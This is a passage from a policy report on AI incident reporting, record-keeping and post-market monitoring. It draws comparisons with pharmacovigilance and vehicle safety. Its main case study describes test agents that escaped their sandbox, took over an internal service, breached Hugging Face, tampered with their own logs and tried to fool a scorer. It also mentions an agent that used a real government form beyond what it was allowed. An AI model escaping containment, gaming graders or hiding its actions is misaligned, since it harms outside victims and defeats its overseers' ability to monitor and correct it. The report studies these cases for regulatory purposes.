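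The American reports contain much less information. California requires the report to state the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

### The Hugging Face incident: what OpenAI knew and when

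In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran them as agents in an environment that it meant to isolate from the internet. The agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data sets.

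Signs had been appearing for two months. According to OpenAI, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other on an internal software service in May, and by 26 May some had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research environment. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue.

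On 5 July, after the service failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI later established that its agents had done this. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and added new restrictions, then resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise the significance of the agents' communication.

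Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate activity in their own research systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken some of the same credentials. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI had good evidence that it was the source. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

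OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, together with a separate analysis by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the outside researchers identified about 1,200 agents that had used the improvised message board, about 700 of which later took part in the attack.

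### Filling in the Code's fields

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI also notified the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Reports under the Code go to officials, not the public. The table below fills in the Code's nine fields from what OpenAI, METR, Redwood Research and journalists have published.

| Field | What public accounts supply | What they leave open |
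|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | 8 to 13 July 2026 | Whether the incident began in May |
| 2. Harm and victim | Hugging Face: agents ran code on production servers, took credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories | Full cost to Hugging Face |
| 3. Chain of events | Agents left the test environment, found exposed login details and used them against Hugging Face | Why staff let testing continue after earlier alerts |
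| 4. Model involved | Mainly an unreleased research model; also GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards | Exact version of the research model |
| 5. Material showing the model's involvement | Agents' transcripts and reasoning text; monitoring alerts; Hugging Face's records | How far agents' tampering with their own logs affects this evidence |
| 6. Developer's response | Stopped the tests; told Hugging Face; shut down the research model's family by 29 July; began strengthening isolation and monitoring | Whether the changes work |
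| 7. Advice to authorities | None | Whether OpenAI gave any |
| 8. Root cause | Tasks that may have been impossible; very large reasoning budgets; a model trained for persistence; weak isolation and monitoring | The exact instructions to the agents; an independent finding on the safeguards |
| 9. Related patterns and near misses | Message board and internet access in May; takeover of OpenAI's own service, found on 5 July | How often similar events occurred in other training and tests |

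An initial report needs only the first seven fields. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach expired on 25 July. By then OpenAI could have given rough answers to most of the seven, and the Code lets a developer record that it does not yet have the rest.

Later reports are needed because the first explanation of the root cause may be wrong. In July OpenAI believed that its agents had broken in to steal the answers to the test. In August METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents could already produce those answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting answers obtained by cheating. A developer that acted only on the July explanation might have hidden its test answers better without addressing the real problem.

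If the incident was still unresolved, an update was due by 22 August. The deadline for the final report depends on when the incident was resolved, but the Code does not define resolution. If OpenAI resolved it on 29 July by shutting down the last known copy of the research model, the final report was due within 60 days, by 27 September. If resolution means fixing the cause, the 60-day period may not have started.

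### Whether OpenAI had to report

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), published in the American legal publication Lawfare, concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Other lawyers and analysts doubt that even this incident was reportable, for two reasons.

One is the type of harm. Nobody died and no power station stopped, and Fischer and Presta say the Act's definition arguably does not cover the attack. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Still, a takeover of a company's production servers could reasonably count as serious harm to property. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, also lists cyberattacks by name.

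The event also happened during an internal test, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, the exclusion leaves no clear channel for reporting an unreleased model to the AI Office. But MLex (2026) notes that the exemption does not extend to real-world testing, and that nobody knows how it applies when a model escapes from a contained test. The escape affected the real world, but it is odd to call an accident real-world testing. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.

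This case was comparatively easy because it had an outside victim, the victim had already gone public, and one of the two models belonged to a commercial product line. In a future case, a single research model might damage only its developer's own network. The developer could then argue that no one suffered serious harm and that the model was never on the market, and it might be right on both points.

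Two other OpenAI incidents show how uncertain the threshold is. The Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about agents that took over a German website in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, discovered later, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

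A California state emergency official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a type that did not occur. The fourth is deception of the developer, and in July Arnold and Llerena did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

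Sixteen days after the hearing, METR and Redwood Research added evidence on that point, reporting that agents had tampered with their own logs. The tampering makes deception easier to establish, although the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. California would still have to find that the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that regulators need a report to answer such questions, so the law should not make reporting depend on the answers.

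New York and Illinois will have shorter deadlines but the same definition, so the result there would probably be the same. The federal government has started to ask for more. A White House task force declared in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then assigned an official to design the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). That same month, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training.

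Other laws may apply regardless of what AI law requires. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that under EU and British data protection law, a breach of personal data is reportable even if no human attacker was involved. That duty depends on whose data leaked, so meeting it would not produce an account of why the model misbehaved.

### Harm during internal testing

Developers have a fair argument against having to report what happens in tests. They run dangerous-capability tests to provoke bad behaviour, so a company that tests thoroughly will see more of it than one that barely tests. If they had to report to the government every time a model succeeded in a hacking exercise, the careful company would have the worst record.

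Drug law deals with the same difficulty by separating expected from unexpected harm. The company running an American clinical trial must report an unexpected suspected reaction within seven days if it is fatal or life-threatening, and within 15 days if it is otherwise serious. This duty applies even though the drug is not on the market and trials are known to carry risks, because other patients are still taking the drug.

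For AI, the most practical dividing line is whether the effects left the test environment. A model that attacks a dummy network inside its test is doing what the testers asked, but an attack on a stranger's network harms someone who never agreed to take part. The law should treat that harm like harm from a released product. Fischer and Presta describe how Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test and Google told the public nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked. By this standard, all such cases would be reportable.

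The takeover of OpenAI's own software service lies between these cases, because it broke through a safeguard but harmed no outsider. If it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, and if OpenAI had recognised its agents' role on 5 July, a report would have been due by 10 July. The compromise of Hugging Face's servers began on 11 July, so the AI Office could hardly have stopped it in time. But someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents had done and why it was safe to restart the tests, and might have found it difficult to justify restarting them.

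### A suicide after long conversations

Suppose a 19-year-old student takes his own life after months of nightly conversations with a chatbot. His parents find the conversations and write to the developer. If the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk, the Code requires the developer to file a report within ten days of becoming aware of the model's involvement, provided it knows or reasonably suspects that the model led to the death, even indirectly. In California, a single suicide would almost never meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

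The developer can't treat every such death as reportable merely because the person had used its product. The worldwide suicide rate is about nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 9,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Reporting all of these deaths would swamp the AI Office and intrude on thousands of families.

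But waiting for proof would be worse, because the developer will rarely be able to show that a person would have lived without the chatbot. A drug company has the same difficulty with an antidepressant. The test in drug law is instead whether someone suspects the product. When a doctor or a relative reports that a patient died after taking a medicine, the company normally treats the report itself as a sign that they suspect the medicine.

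A similar rule would suit chatbots. The developer should report if a relative, doctor or coroner links the death to the conversations, unless its own review clearly rules out a link. It should also report if the review finds that the model encouraged the person, helped with a plan or discouraged them from seeking help. In the student's case, the parents' letter would be enough to require a report. The developer would look up the conversations, preserve them along with the model's configuration, and report what it knew.

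Some of this may be impossible. If the student used a false name or deleted his history, the developer depends on the copy his parents found and should record that gap. The developer's lawyers may worry that a report would look like a confession, but act legal notes that the Commission does not treat reporting a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. US drug and device rules contain similar assurances. A court might still let the family's lawyer see the report, so these assurances remove only part of the risk.

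One report also cannot show whether the model raises the risk of suicide, which takes patterns across many cases.

### Near misses and events that nobody has to report

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Developers have to report near misses only in the ninth field of an incident report, as background to a serious incident. A developer that has near misses but no serious incident therefore doesn't have to file an incident report, though it may have to update its Model Report.

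Hoefer describes such a case at Anthropic in 2026. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found and used the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The same mistake on a website that accepts payments or medical orders could have hurt somebody.

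GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends making near misses reportable, including those in training, testing and internal use. The case for this is strongest where serious accidents are rare, because near misses then supply most of the evidence. Near misses are hard to identify because someone has to judge what could have happened. Almost any wrong answer about medicine could have killed someone, so a broad definition would cover millions of conversations a day.

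A workable definition would require that a particular safeguard failed, or that only luck or an outsider prevented serious harm. If a filter blocks a dangerous answer, the safeguard has worked and there is nothing to report. But if the model sends a patient the wrong dose and a pharmacist happens to notice the error, the event belongs in the file.

People also have to be willing to report their own mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation that removes names from reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. GovAI suggests piloting similar "safe harbours" for AI developers. The comparison is imperfect, because a pilot has usually not made money from the error. A safe harbour for a company should protect the report but not the conduct it describes, so that a regulator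 could still act on evidence from elsewhere.

A developer should keep a file on serious events that it decides not to report, even if the law doesn't require one. Ordinary workplaces already keep such records. STFC's *SC05*, the incident code of a British public research body, covers any event that "could or did" injure people or damage property, although the law requires the organisation to report only certain kinds to the safety regulator.

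An incident file could have connected the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. Other staff handled the alert of 27 June, and responders dealt with the failed service on 5 July. If the first team had opened a file and the staff on call had been required to search for related events, those staff would have learned in June that agents had already reached the internet. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

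The entry for an unreported event can be short. It needs the facts, the model's configuration, any related events, the decision, the reasons for it, who made it, and what new information would reopen it. That last item would have helped in California, where the most relevant evidence came after officials had decided.

The main objection is again litigation, since an injured person's lawyer could use the file as a list of what the company chose not to disclose. But the logs and chat messages exist anyway, and a lawyer who finds warnings in them will ask why nobody followed up. The company can answer better if it has a dated note giving a sensible reason. Lawmakers could make such notes mandatory by copying the FDA's rule, which requires device companies to record their reasons.

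### METR's call for independent investigation

METR wants developers to systematically log every case in which an agent clearly acts against the intentions of its developers or users, and to investigate the worst cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It proposes that independent researchers lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at major developers in a May 2026 report, including escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to cover up.

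An investigation would establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived anyone or worked together. It would then look for the cause in training and check whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. Investigators would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish basic facts quickly.

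The work on the Hugging Face attack shows the value of outside investigators. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and corrected the accepted explanation of the attack. But OpenAI set the limits of their investigation. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the failures. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, praised the report but said that it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

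That criticism concerns investigations that depend on a company's permission, and it supports METR's case for wider access. But there are also reasons to be cautious about the proposal. Letting outsiders run an unreleased model with its safeguards off creates another route for theft. METR is also one of the few organisations with the skills to do the work it recommends, so it would be an obvious candidate for that work. Arnold and Llerena warn more generally that badly designed duties can discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that faces a three-month inquiry whenever it finds a serious fault may look less hard for faults.

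GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It would also require developers to preserve specified data and share the lessons with the industry. As in aviation, a public body could choose the investigators and set their questions, while the developer gave them secure access on its premises. Under that arrangement, OpenAI could not have excluded the events of May or the performance of its safeguards from the investigation.

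## Signal detection and periodic safety reports

An incident file can show what happened to one person, but not whether a product makes that kind of harm more common. Analysts have to compare large numbers of reports to separate coincidence from cause.

In December 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* to ask whether other doctors had seen limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. Regulators now keep databases of suspected reactions reported by doctors, patients and companies. To find signals, analysts look for reactions reported unusually often with a particular drug. A signal is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and a harm strongly enough to deserve investigation.

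### The proportional reporting ratio

The simplest statistical tool for this is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of a product's reports that mention a certain harm with the same share for all other products:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Suppose a developer receives 14,000 reports about its models, and 2,000 of them concern one version:

| | Reports mentioning delusions | Other reports | Total |
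|---|---|---|---|
| Version under review | a = 40 | b = 1,960 | 2,000 |
| All other versions | c = 60 | d = 11,940 | 12,000 |

Delusions appear in 2 per cent of the reports on this version and 0.5 per cent of the reports on the others, so the ratio is 4. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, this version would have had 10 such reports instead of 40.

The ratio would also be 4 if two reports out of 100 mentioned delusions, but two reports could easily be due to chance. The review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives a common rule for filtering out such cases. The ratio must be at least 2, there must be at least three reports, and a chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, must give at least 4. In the earlier example, the chi-squared value is about 52, and the 95 per cent confidence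 interval for the ratio runs from 2.7 to 6.0.

### What a ratio of 4 means

An unusually large share of complaints about this version involve delusions, but this does not establish that the version causes delusions or that its users are four times as likely to have them.

Suppose people had 40 million conversations with this version and 60 million with the others. Each group then produced one delusion report per million conversations, and the ratio is 4 only because users of the other versions complained more about everything else, such as slow answers or wrong sums. Drug analysts often cannot calculate the equivalent rate because they don't know how many people took each drug.

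Other innocent explanations are possible. A newspaper story about the version may have prompted people to report delusions they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The developer can check for this by calculating the ratio for each month and seeing whether it jumped after the story. People already prone to delusions may prefer the version because it is warmer. Some of the 40 reports may also be duplicates, if a user, a relative and a journalist each described the same case.

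A low ratio can also mislead, through an effect analysts call masking. If an older model had produced another 400 delusion reports, the other versions would have 460 in 12,400, or 3.7 per cent. The ratio for the version under review would fall to about 0.5, although that version had not changed.

A high ratio is therefore a reason to read the reports. Analysts check whether the harm is already known, whether the timing fits and whether the cases resemble each other. If 25 of the 40 users had delusions before they opened an account, the signal is weak, but if most became delusional after weeks of long conversations with the memory feature on, the developer has a specific hypothesis to test. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) guideline *Good pharmacovigilance practices GVP Module IX Addendum I* similarly supplements the ratios with other statistical and clinical summaries.

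Researchers often aren't this cautious. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* cites a review of 100 randomly chosen studies, many of which overstated the evidence of causation, handled biases poorly or used disproportionality ratios to rank drugs by safety. *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (2024) found that published articles on these analyses generally describe their methods and results badly.

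The method works best for rare harms that doctors readily blame on drugs, and poorly for common ones. For example, the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) raised the risk of heart attacks, but doctors do not usually suspect a painkiller when an elderly patient has a heart attack. According to the same review, analysts using insurance claims and medical records could have found the problem about four years earlier than they did from individual reports.

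### Periodic reports on medicines

A drug company must look for safety signals itself rather than wait for a regulator to notice them. EU law also requires it to submit periodic safety update reports (PSURs). By default, these are due every six months for the medicine's first two years on the market, every year for the next two, and every three years after that. EMA sets different intervals for many active substances.

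The company estimates how many people have taken the medicine and describes who they are. It tabulates the reactions reported in the period and since launch, then lists every signal it opened, closed or is still investigating. It also covers new studies and any safety action by a regulator elsewhere. It must then judge from this evidence whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. Regulators assess the reports on products with the same active substance together and can respond by changing the warnings or suspending sales.

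The risk management plan sets out what the company should look for between reports. It lists the important known and suspected risks, and the important gaps in the company's knowledge. For each one, the company explains how it will learn more and how it will reduce the risk. If nobody tested a new epilepsy drug on pregnant women, the plan might commit the company to a register of pregnancies, and later PSURs would report the results.

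The list of gaps would suit a foundation model well. A developer might have tested its model only in English, with adults, in conversations of 20 messages. Its plan would list other languages, teenagers and conversations lasting months as gaps, with a study and a date for each. Developers rarely publish test results in this form, so readers can't easily tell whether a model did well on a subject or was never tested on it.

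### The master file and the qualified person

EU drug companies must also keep a pharmacovigilance system master file, which documents how the company keeps its safety records. It describes who collects reports and where, which databases they use, how they check quality, and which tasks contractors perform. It includes performance measures, such as the share of reports sent on time, and a log of changes to the file.

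An inspector can use the master file to follow a report through the company. If a Portuguese patient calls a contractor's helpline to report a reaction to a medicine, the file should show which database the call goes into, who decides whether the reaction is serious, and how the report reaches the authorities. If an audit finds a major fault, such as a helpline that lost two weeks of messages, the company must note the fault in the file and may remove the note only after fixing it.

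EU law requires every company that holds a drug approval to have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, who must live and work in the EU and be permanently available to the company. This person sets up and maintains the pharmacovigilance system, oversees the PSURs and is the authorities' point of contact. The company must give the qualified person enough authority to change the system, but it remains legally responsible itself.

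The main benefit of putting one person in charge of safety monitoring is that staff know whom to tell about problems. Without that person, the complaints team, the statisticians and the engineers can each assume that someone else is combining their findings.

### Quarterly data from vehicle makers

In July 1998, Samuel Boyden, an analyst at the insurer State Farm, told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle regulator, about 21 cases in which the tread had come off Firestone tyres. The agency did not open an investigation until May 2000. Firestone recalled 6.5 million tyres that August, and NHTSA eventually linked the failures to 271 deaths.

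Rules issued under the TREAD Act of 2000 require companies that make at least 5,000 light vehicles a year to send NHTSA early-warning data every quarter. The companies list each claim that a defect killed or injured someone. They also count property damage claims, complaints, warranty claims and reports from their own staff, by model, model year and part of the vehicle, such as the steering or airbags. They include production figures so that NHTSA can calculate rates, such as brake complaints per 10,000 cars.

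These data don't depend on a manufacturer deciding that its product has a defect, but someone still has to interpret them. In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed investigating airbags that had failed to inflate in the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion, two of the General Motors cars with the faulty ignition switch. The official cited 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports. Colleagues saw no trend that set these cars apart from comparable ones, and the agency dropped the proposal, seven years before General Motors recalled the cars.

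The quality of the data also depends on what companies report. In 2014 Honda admitted that it had failed to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over about 11 years.

### How much these systems miss

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study had estimated how many drug reactions occurred, for example by searching hospital records, and compared that with the number reported. The median estimate was that 94 per cent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82 and 98 per cent. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some settings. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median unreported share was 85 per cent.

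Under-reporting can distort the reporting ratio because people report some harms more often than others. Both shares in the ratio would stay the same if every harm were under-reported equally, but doctors are more likely to report reactions to new drugs, reactions in the news and harms they already associate with medicines. The studies are at least 20 years old and online forms have made reporting easier, but even a fourfold increase in the share of reactions reported, from 6 to 24 per cent, would leave most unreported.

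Manufacturers' legal duty to report produces more complete reports, though they are often late. In the BMJ, Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined more than 4.4 million first reports that device makers had sent to the FDA about events between September 2019 and December 2022. Most of these reports should have arrived within 30 days. About 71 per cent did, 4.5 per cent took between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1 per cent took longer. The remaining 15.5 per cent had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could fix much of the problem by pursuing a few companies. The study could not count reports that manufacturers never sent.

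In *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's device database for roughly 950 AI-enabled devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, and linked 943 reports to 823 of the devices' clearances. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all of these reports. The other devices probably failed more often than was reported.

The reporting form works better for a pump that stops than for software that makes slightly too many errors. Suppose a program for finding strokes on brain scans misses 8 per cent of them in testing and 12 per cent in a hospital with newer scanners. Every program misses some strokes, so no single miss looks like a malfunction, and a radiologist who catches one just corrects it without filing a report. Babic and colleagues note that the form has no good place to record this kind of problem, where the patients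 or the equipment have changed since training. A single mistake by a foundation model usually doesn't look like a malfunction either.

### What a developer can measure

A developer that runs its own model and attaches the configuration code to each output can calculate delusion reports per million conversations instead of using the reporting ratio.

A developer can also run experiments. Suppose it releases a new version to a random million of its users while a second random million keep the old one. If 150 people in the first group report delusions and 100 in the second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the developer assigned the versions at random, neither news coverage nor the kind of user each version attracts should explain the gap. A drug company would need a clinical trial to learn the same thing.

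The developer can also search conversations for signs of harm instead of waiting for reports. But rare harms are hard to count this way because false alarms can outnumber real cases. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or 1,500 in a million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If an automatic classifier catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it flags about 11,400 people per million, and only one in eight is a genuine case. People have to review a sample to correct the count. If the developer then improves the classifier, the number of cases may appear to rise or fall even if the true number hasn't changed.

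Whoever does the counting also needs to get the information, but *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) shows that it is often split between companies. Even when a cloud host can count the traffic, only the firm that built the product may know what people use it for. The paper suggests that governments ask for figures such as total use and use by industry, much as the US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI.

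Pooling the data matters because each builder sees only part of a pattern. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise patients' stays, draft notes from appointments and write discharge instructions. Each tool occasionally leaves something out. The hospital has to combine the data from all three to see that the model drops information from very long inputs.

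Combining the tools' counts makes a problem easier to detect. Suppose the hospital expects three omissions a month from each of three tools, but each produces six. Chance alone would give six or more from a single tool about 8 per cent of the time, so nobody would be alarmed. Together the tools produce 18 omissions instead of the expected nine, and chance would give a total that high only about 0.5 per cent of the time. A developer could combine counts in the same way across thousands of businesses if their contracts allowed it. Kellogg and colleagues propose that hospitals using the same models pool their findings themselves.

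### Separating exposure from harm

Incident counts for an AI system can rise because the system has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because journalists have become more interested. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies an idea from epidemiology, estimating exposure (the opportunities for harm) separately from harm and comparing how both changed between two periods.

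| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating: act urgently | Mitigating: keep watching |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating: protect the people still affected | Receding: continue as before |

If the evidence is too weak, the analyst calls the trend unclassifiable.

The main example is American users who talk to chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Exposure is the number of these conversations, and harm is the number in which the chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm or fails to discourage it.

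| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Harm: conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% |

The percentage of chatbot conversations with bad responses fell, while the total number of bad responses grew by 1.6 million. The framework's term for this is "mitigating", which sounds more reassuring than it should. A company could truthfully report only the falling percentage, and a regulator only the rising total, so a periodic report needs both.

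These rough estimates extend OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot. OpenAI's percentages of bad responses came from conversations it classed as challenging, so applying them to all conversations about suicide probably exaggerates the harm. The calculation also assumes that the share of bad responses stayed at 60 per cent until July 2025, so all the improvement comes from the last five months. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that "mitigating" is the right label at 59 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for "escalating" and 32 per cent for no clear answer. OpenAI could calculate its own figures far more accurately from its records.

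Even so, the example shows how little incident reports capture. For the same question, the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news stories, had two matching entries in 2024 and 12 in 2025.

The framework works less well for deliberate misuse. It could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose their attempts and nobody counts the failed ones. This is a serious gap for the EU's Code of Practice, which is largely about such risks.

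### Harms without an event

Some harms produce almost no individual reports. A programmer who slowly forgets how to find bugs without help can't give a date when the harm occurred. Someone whose political views shift after months of slanted answers may not notice the change, and would probably not call it harm.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, found one such effect by comparing patients examined before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload might explain some of the fall. But no incident system would have found this fall, because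 each missed growth looked like an ordinary miss.

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that detecting harms this diffuse or private requires surveys and data from the companies. For manipulation, a developer could ask a random sample of users about their opinions before and after three months of use, and compare their answers with those of people who used a different version. It could test users' skills in the same way. A risk management plan would be the natural place to commit to such studies, since complaint counts will not show that they are needed.

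### What AI law has instead

The EU's Code of Practice has an equivalent for most of these records, but in a looser form:

| Purpose | Medicines and vehicles | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding patterns | Continuous review of reports, with standard methods | Measure 3.5, with a choice of methods |
| Periodic report | PSUR, due even if nothing has changed | Six-monthly Model Report update, with exceptions |
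| Amount of use | Patients treated; vehicles made | Description of use, with no required figures |
| How the system works | Master file | Safety and security framework |
| Who answers for it | One qualified person | Four roles spread across the company |
| Quarterly data | Counts of claims and complaints by component | California's summaries of risk from internal use |

Developers monitor their models under Measure 3.5 to find out whether the risks are still acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the text lists 11 example methods, including logging, user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, talks with affected groups, and checks of public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. A developer that runs its own chatbot on the model must monitor the model there too.

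The Code also requires developers to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as at least as safe as one already assessed are exempt. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. Drug law has nothing quite like these requirements, which may compensate for some of the faults of self-monitoring.

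Measure 3.5 lacks a method for analysing what the developer collects. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor the AI Act specifies one. Two developers could receive the same complaints, and one could calculate complaint rates for each model version while the other read only a few. The measure also covers only systemic risks, so a developer could leave out a steady rise in wrong medical advice if it judged that this was not a systemic risk.

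The six-monthly update of the Model Report resembles a PSUR, but a developer can skip it if the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed. That exception would make no sense for a medicine, whose chemistry stays the same for decades. The PSUR exists because doctors learn more about a medicine and give it to new kinds of patient. A model with the same weights can likewise become more harmful if millions of teenagers start using it as a friend. That change of use should trigger an update, but the developer would have to notice it first.

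The update is also required only for a developer's most capable models, although many people still use older and cheaper ones. A better rule would require figures every six months for every widely used model: the number of users and conversations, complaints by type and version, and signals opened and closed. The developer could fill in most of these figures automatically and do the full risk assessment only when something had changed.

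The safety and security framework is the closest thing to a master file. It describes the developer's processes and who is responsible for them. At least once a year, the developer must assess whether the framework is still adequate and list any times it didn't follow the framework, with the reasons. This resembles the audit note in a drug company's master file. But the Code requires only a high-level description, so an inspector couldn't use the framework to trace an individual user's complaint to a decision.

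Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. A developer meets the main requirement if a board committee oversees risk management, the executives who run research or products own the risks, another executive supports and monitors their work, and an internal auditor or similar person checks the whole system. The monitoring executive must not also run research or product development. Small and medium-sized companies can use simpler arrangements. The developer must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

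The separation is an improvement on a single qualified person, who could be a junior employee despite the title. But it gives the AI Office no named contact for a pattern of complaints, and each of the four people could assume that someone else is handling it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, says that this part of the commitment needs the most clarification and offers a detailed checklist. A developer could combine the two approaches by making its monitoring executive the AI Office's named contact, with the right to see every complaint, alert and incident file.

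California's summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use are closest in timing to the vehicle makers' data, since they are due every three months by default. But a car company must send counts in fixed categories, while SB 53 requires only a summary of any risk assessment, in whatever form the developer chooses. As a result, officials can't compare one company with another, or one quarter with the last.

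For models used only inside a company, a useful quarterly report would state how many hours agents had worked, how often monitoring software had flagged them, and how often they had reached a system they were not supposed to use. OpenAI's report for April to June 2026 would have included the agents that reached the internet in May and the alert of 27 June. Vehicle makers have 60 days after the end of the quarter to report. On that timetable, OpenAI's report would have been due on 29 August, more than six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, so quarterly reporting is too slow to stop an incident like that one.

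## How long records must be kept

A retention rule sets how long records must be kept and which event starts that period. Suppose a company sells the same machine from 2010 to 2030 and must keep its design file for ten years. If the period starts with the first sale, the company can discard the file in 2020 and go on selling the machine for another decade. If it starts with the last sale, the company must keep the file until 2040.

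### Periods in product safety law

| Record | Length | Starting event |
|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices: technical file | 10 years; 15 for implants | The maker places the last unit on the market |
| US medical devices: event file | 2 years or the device's expected life, whichever is longer | The event, for the two-year period |
| US medicines: reports of harm | 10 years | Not stated |
| EU medicines: safety data on each product | 10 years | The medicine's authorisation ends |
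| US vehicles: records of possible safety defects | 10 years | The maker creates or receives the record |
| US chemicals: employees' allegations of harm | 30 years | The company first learns of the allegation |
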